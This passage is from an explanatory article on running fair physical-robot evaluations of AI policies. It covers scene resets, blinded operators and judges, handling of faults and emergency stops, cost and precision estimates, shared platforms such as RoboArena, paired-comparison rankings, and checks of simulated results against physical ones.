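Yakefu and colleagues regard lighting changes and slow camera drift as disturbances that a good model should handle. This is reasonable for testing one model, but if two models are tested weeks apart, drift can look like a difference between them.

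Before every episode, the operator restores the scene to a recorded state. In RoboChallenge, the operator sees a reference photograph overlaid on the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for its physical tests, where operators took 14 seconds on average to restore a scene with five objects. Its standard frame holds the arms and cameras in place, and curtains and lamps keep the lighting constant. No reset is exact, however, so the software should save a photograph of each actual starting state.

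Ideally, the operator resets the scene before software picks a model at random, then supervises the run without knowing which model was picked. This prevents the operator from giving a favoured model an easier start. Yakefu and colleagues propose this procedure for direct comparisons, though their ordinary rankings don't use it.

Language models are harder to disguise than most robot policies because an operator may recognise one by its two-minute pauses. A separate judge could watch the video with the pauses cut out.

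During the episode, the operator touches nothing except the emergency stop.

### Judging and publishing

In RoboDojo's physical tests, three people score each video without knowing which policy it shows. Chen and colleagues discard samples with large disagreements and average the remaining scores. This could bias the results if the discarded samples come mostly from one policy. It would be safer to keep every trial and have another judge settle the disagreements.

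A sensor can sometimes replace the judges. armnet, a small online service, gives each policy 20 attempts at pressing two buttons with a two-armed robot. The button box detects the presses and the buttons spring back, so no one has to judge the result or reset the scene. Few household tasks can be scored and reset this easily.

Publishing every episode lets readers check the scoring and see how the robot failed. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robot learning, does this for its main comparisons. It also publishes each outcome and the list of starting states, so readers can check that the policies started from matching scenes. Chen and colleagues publish videos and scores for their official leaderboard and let developers appeal against scoring errors.

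### How a trial goes wrong

Most problems leave signs in the records:

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration drifts | The scripted routine misses its marks, or all models get worse during a session | Stop, recalibrate and repeat the affected layouts for every model |
| Resets are uneven | Starting photographs differ more from the reference for one model | Set a maximum difference and check it before each start |
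| The operator helps | A hand appears in the video, or success depends on who is on duty | Count any helpful touch as a failure and record it |
| Researchers discard "hardware failures" | Episode numbers are missing, mostly for one model | Decide on exclusions without knowing the model or result |
| Emergency stops count inconsistently | Similar videos have different labels | Write one rule and have a second person apply it |

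Hardware failures are the hardest to handle fairly. When a robot breaks down, RoboChallenge cancels the running evaluation and resumes the job after repairs. This is fair unless the model caused the fault, as when GPT-6 Astra's repeated grasps overheated a robot hand. A sensible rule is to count a fault as a failure if the model's commands caused it, and to repeat the episode if the cause was external, such as a power cut or an outage at the model's provider.

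*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) gives a good example of excluding trials fairly. Its main comparison has 28 blocks, each with one instruction and one layout, and all five policies ran three times in every block, for 420 trials in total. The researchers left out five more blocks because they couldn't reproduce the layouts reliably. They decided this before scoring, and the exclusion removed the same trials for every policy.

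Inconsistent rules for counting emergency stops can favour the most dangerous model. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 20 episodes, fails in 5 and has to be stopped in 5. Its success rate is 50% if the stops count as failures but 67% if the researchers leave them out. Reporting the number of stops separately also shows which models are unsafe.

### What 400 episodes cost

A test of five models on eight tasks, with ten layouts per task and each model attempting each layout once, takes 400 episodes, or 80 per model. If each episode lasts half an hour, a single robot would run for 200 hours, not counting resets. Resets of 14 seconds would add only about an hour and a half, but five-minute resets would add 33 hours, bringing the total to almost six 40-hour weeks.

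A pilot is the best way to estimate how long an episode will take. On RoboDojo's physical tests, the VLA π0.5 finished 180 trials in 202 minutes, including resets. Language models have usually been much slower, but this is changing. In November 2026, Playground reported that the best language model completed a tenth of the hardest tasks on a physical version of RoboDojo, at about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens per completed task.

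If those figures include failed attempts, as Playground's projection implies, each attempt took about three minutes and cost about $12. At those rates, the 400 episodes would take 20 hours and cost $4,600 in tokens, and five-minute resets would take longer than the episodes.

The next table shows how precision changes when the designer uses fewer layouts or repeats. It uses the variance formula and the invented agent (60% success on average) from the discussion of layouts. The claim covers only these eight tasks.

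| Layouts per task | Attempts per layout | Episodes, five models | Robot-hours | Standard error for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 800 | 400 | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 1 | 400 | 200 | 5.5 points |
| 5 | 2 | 400 | 200 | 6.1 points |
| 5 | 1 | 200 | 100 | 7.7 points |

Starting from the largest design, halving either the layouts or the repeats saves 200 hours, but halving the repeats costs less precision.

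With 80 episodes per model, the test has a good chance of distinguishing success rates of 60% and 80%, but not 60% and 70%. Each model attempts each task only ten times, and ten attempts give little information about its success rate on that task. Chen and colleagues repeated their physical evaluation of three policies three times. The overall success rates had standard deviations of at most 1.3 percentage points, but π0.5's success rate on one task, storing an object in a safe, had a standard deviation of 23.1 points.

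Dropping two of the five models would save 80 hours without making the estimates for the other three less precise. Comparing fewer models is often better if it leaves enough time to evaluate each one well.

Another way to save time is to stop resetting the scene between tasks. *ScaleEvals* (2026) compares five policies this way, giving each the same initial scene and time budget. Acrylic barriers keep the objects within the robot's reach. But each task starts from the state the last one left, so a mistake can affect every task that follows. *HolidayFactory 1.0* therefore recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit, or allowing for the dependence between its tasks. Ten tasks in one run may provide much less information than ten separate episodes.

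### Sharing robots and operators

Few laboratories can run hundreds of robot-hours of trials for every comparison. RoboChallenge, which started with ten robots of four types and 30 tabletop tasks, lets users control its robots over the internet while keeping their models on their own computers. This arrangement suits language models, which usually run on a provider's servers. However, Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check which model a user is running or whether a person is secretly helping.

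*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) divided the evaluation of seven policies among seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm. An evaluator sets up any suitable scene, writes an instruction and runs two anonymous policies one after the other from nearly the same starting state. The evaluator then gives each a progress score, says which was better and explains why. For each comparison, the evaluator's laboratory earns a credit towards a comparison of its own policy.

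The scene has to stay the same only within a pair, so laboratories don't need to copy one another's kitchens. Together they can offer far more variety than one laboratory could. The 612 comparisons covered hundreds of instructions.

*Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes RoboColosseum, a much larger project being prepared in collaboration with the AI platform Hugging Face. (It is unrelated to the simulated benchmark RoboColiseum.) RoboColosseum is meant to provide access to more than 100 robots in 140 environments. The partners plan to offer 10,000 hours of evaluation and to publish every attempt, including failures. That would be enough for 50 tests like the 200-hour example, not counting the time for resets. It is too early to say how consistent the resets and scoring will be.

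### From pairs to a ranking

The usual way to turn paired comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy a strength $\theta$ and assumes that policy $A$ beats policy $B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}.$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, A's odds of beating B are 3 to 1. If B also beats C at 3 to 1, the model predicts that A will beat C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. This prediction can be wrong if C is good at the tasks that A does poorly.

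Atreya and colleagues therefore added the effect of the task. Let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Ignoring ties, their model is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_t \nu_t\, \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\bigl[1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\bigr].$$

Here $t$ is a group of similar tasks, $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in that group, and $\tau_t$ is its difficulty. The term $\psi_{A,t}$ is policy $A$'s particular strength or weakness on those tasks. The first factor is the probability that $A$ solves the task, and the factor in brackets is the probability that $B$ doesn't. The groups are inferred from the results, so nobody has to label the tasks.

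To check their rankings, Atreya and colleagues also ran the other five policies on the same tasks, for a total of 4,284 episodes. The rankings from paired comparisons matched the full results better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and the task-aware model's rankings matched them best. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

The check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the full results come from the tasks its evaluators chose. The task-aware model is also very flexible, with about 550 parameters for 612 comparisons at the default of 60 task groups, although penalties keep many of the parameters from becoming extreme.

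A ranking based on pairwise comparisons doesn't show how well any policy works. If policies A and B attempt a task independently and only one succeeds, the odds that it was A are 3 to 1 when their success rates are 90% and 75%, and also when they are 10% and 3.6%. RoboArena's progress scores help show how well each policy performs, so it makes sense to publish them with the ranking.

Letting evaluators choose tasks freely also makes it hard to isolate the effect of one factor, such as a change of camera angle. An evaluator's preference is partly a matter of taste. In 11% of comparisons it didn't match the progress scores, sometimes because one robot had moved more quickly or confidently. Such preferences may be informative, but they don't measure success.

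### Combining simulation and physical tests

A mixed design uses simulation for breadth and physical robots to check the results. NVIDIA reports that rankings from its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, correlate strongly with RoboArena's, which provides some support for this approach.

RoboDojo's simulated and physical rankings agree less well. Among the ten policies tested in both settings, π0.5 scored highest in each. But InternVLA-A1 rose from eighth in simulation to second on the robots, while X-VLA fell from second to fifth. Chen and colleagues stress that the simulated and physical tasks are not matched pairs, so the disagreement doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap. Chance may also explain some of the disagreement, since InternVLA-A1 succeeded in only 13 of its 180 physical trials and X-VLA in 6 of its 180.

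To trace such disagreements, a designer needs simulated copies of the physical tasks. The study could then go as follows:

1. Run all the models on hundreds of simulated layouts, with the clock running while they think.
2. Before any physical trial, draw a random sample of those layouts and build them. Include at least one model that did badly in simulation. If only the simulator's favourites reach the robot, nobody will notice a good model that the simulator underrated.
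3. Run the physical trials with the same instructions, budget and harness.
4. Where the results disagree, change one thing at a time in both settings, such as the time limit, the lighting or the friction of an object.

The physical sample can also correct the simulated average. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of 500 simulated layouts. On the 40 layouts in the physical sample, it succeeds 72% of the time in simulation and 50% on the robot. Subtracting this 22-point gap from 70% gives an estimated physical success rate of about 48% over all 500 layouts. This estimate is better than the physical average alone only if the model tends to succeed and fail on the same layouts in both settings. If the results vary equally in both settings, the correlation between them has to be above about 0.5.

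*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* shows how changing one condition can explain a disagreement between simulated and physical results. On two tasks, turning a mug upright and putting a kiwi in the centre of a table, every policy did better on the physical robot than in simulation. The simulator had a fixed time limit, while a person decided when to end the physical trials. When the researchers applied the simulator's limit to the recordings of the physical mug trials, the success rate fell to a similarly low level, so the gap on that task had little to do with physics. They hadn't yet explained the gap on the kiwi task.

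Researchers can also start with an unexpected result on the robot and look for its cause in a simulator, as Zenkri and Brock did, but they have to use the same model on the robot and in the simulator.

### Reporting checklist

A report on a physical evaluation should include:

- the claim, and the date on which the researchers fixed the plan
- the tasks, layouts and number of attempts, with a photograph of every starting state
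- the robot, cameras and calibration results for each session
- the exact models, settings and harness, including any advice or routines that people wrote for the robot
- the interaction budget and the rules for ending an episode and the study
- the order of the trials, and who knew which model was running
- the success criteria, and how often the judges disagreed
- every intervention, emergency stop, fault and exclusion, with the success rate calculated both with and without the excluded episodes
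- successes and attempts for each model and task, with intervals that allow for repeated layouts
- the total time and cost, including resets and failures
- the video and log of every episode, including the discarded ones
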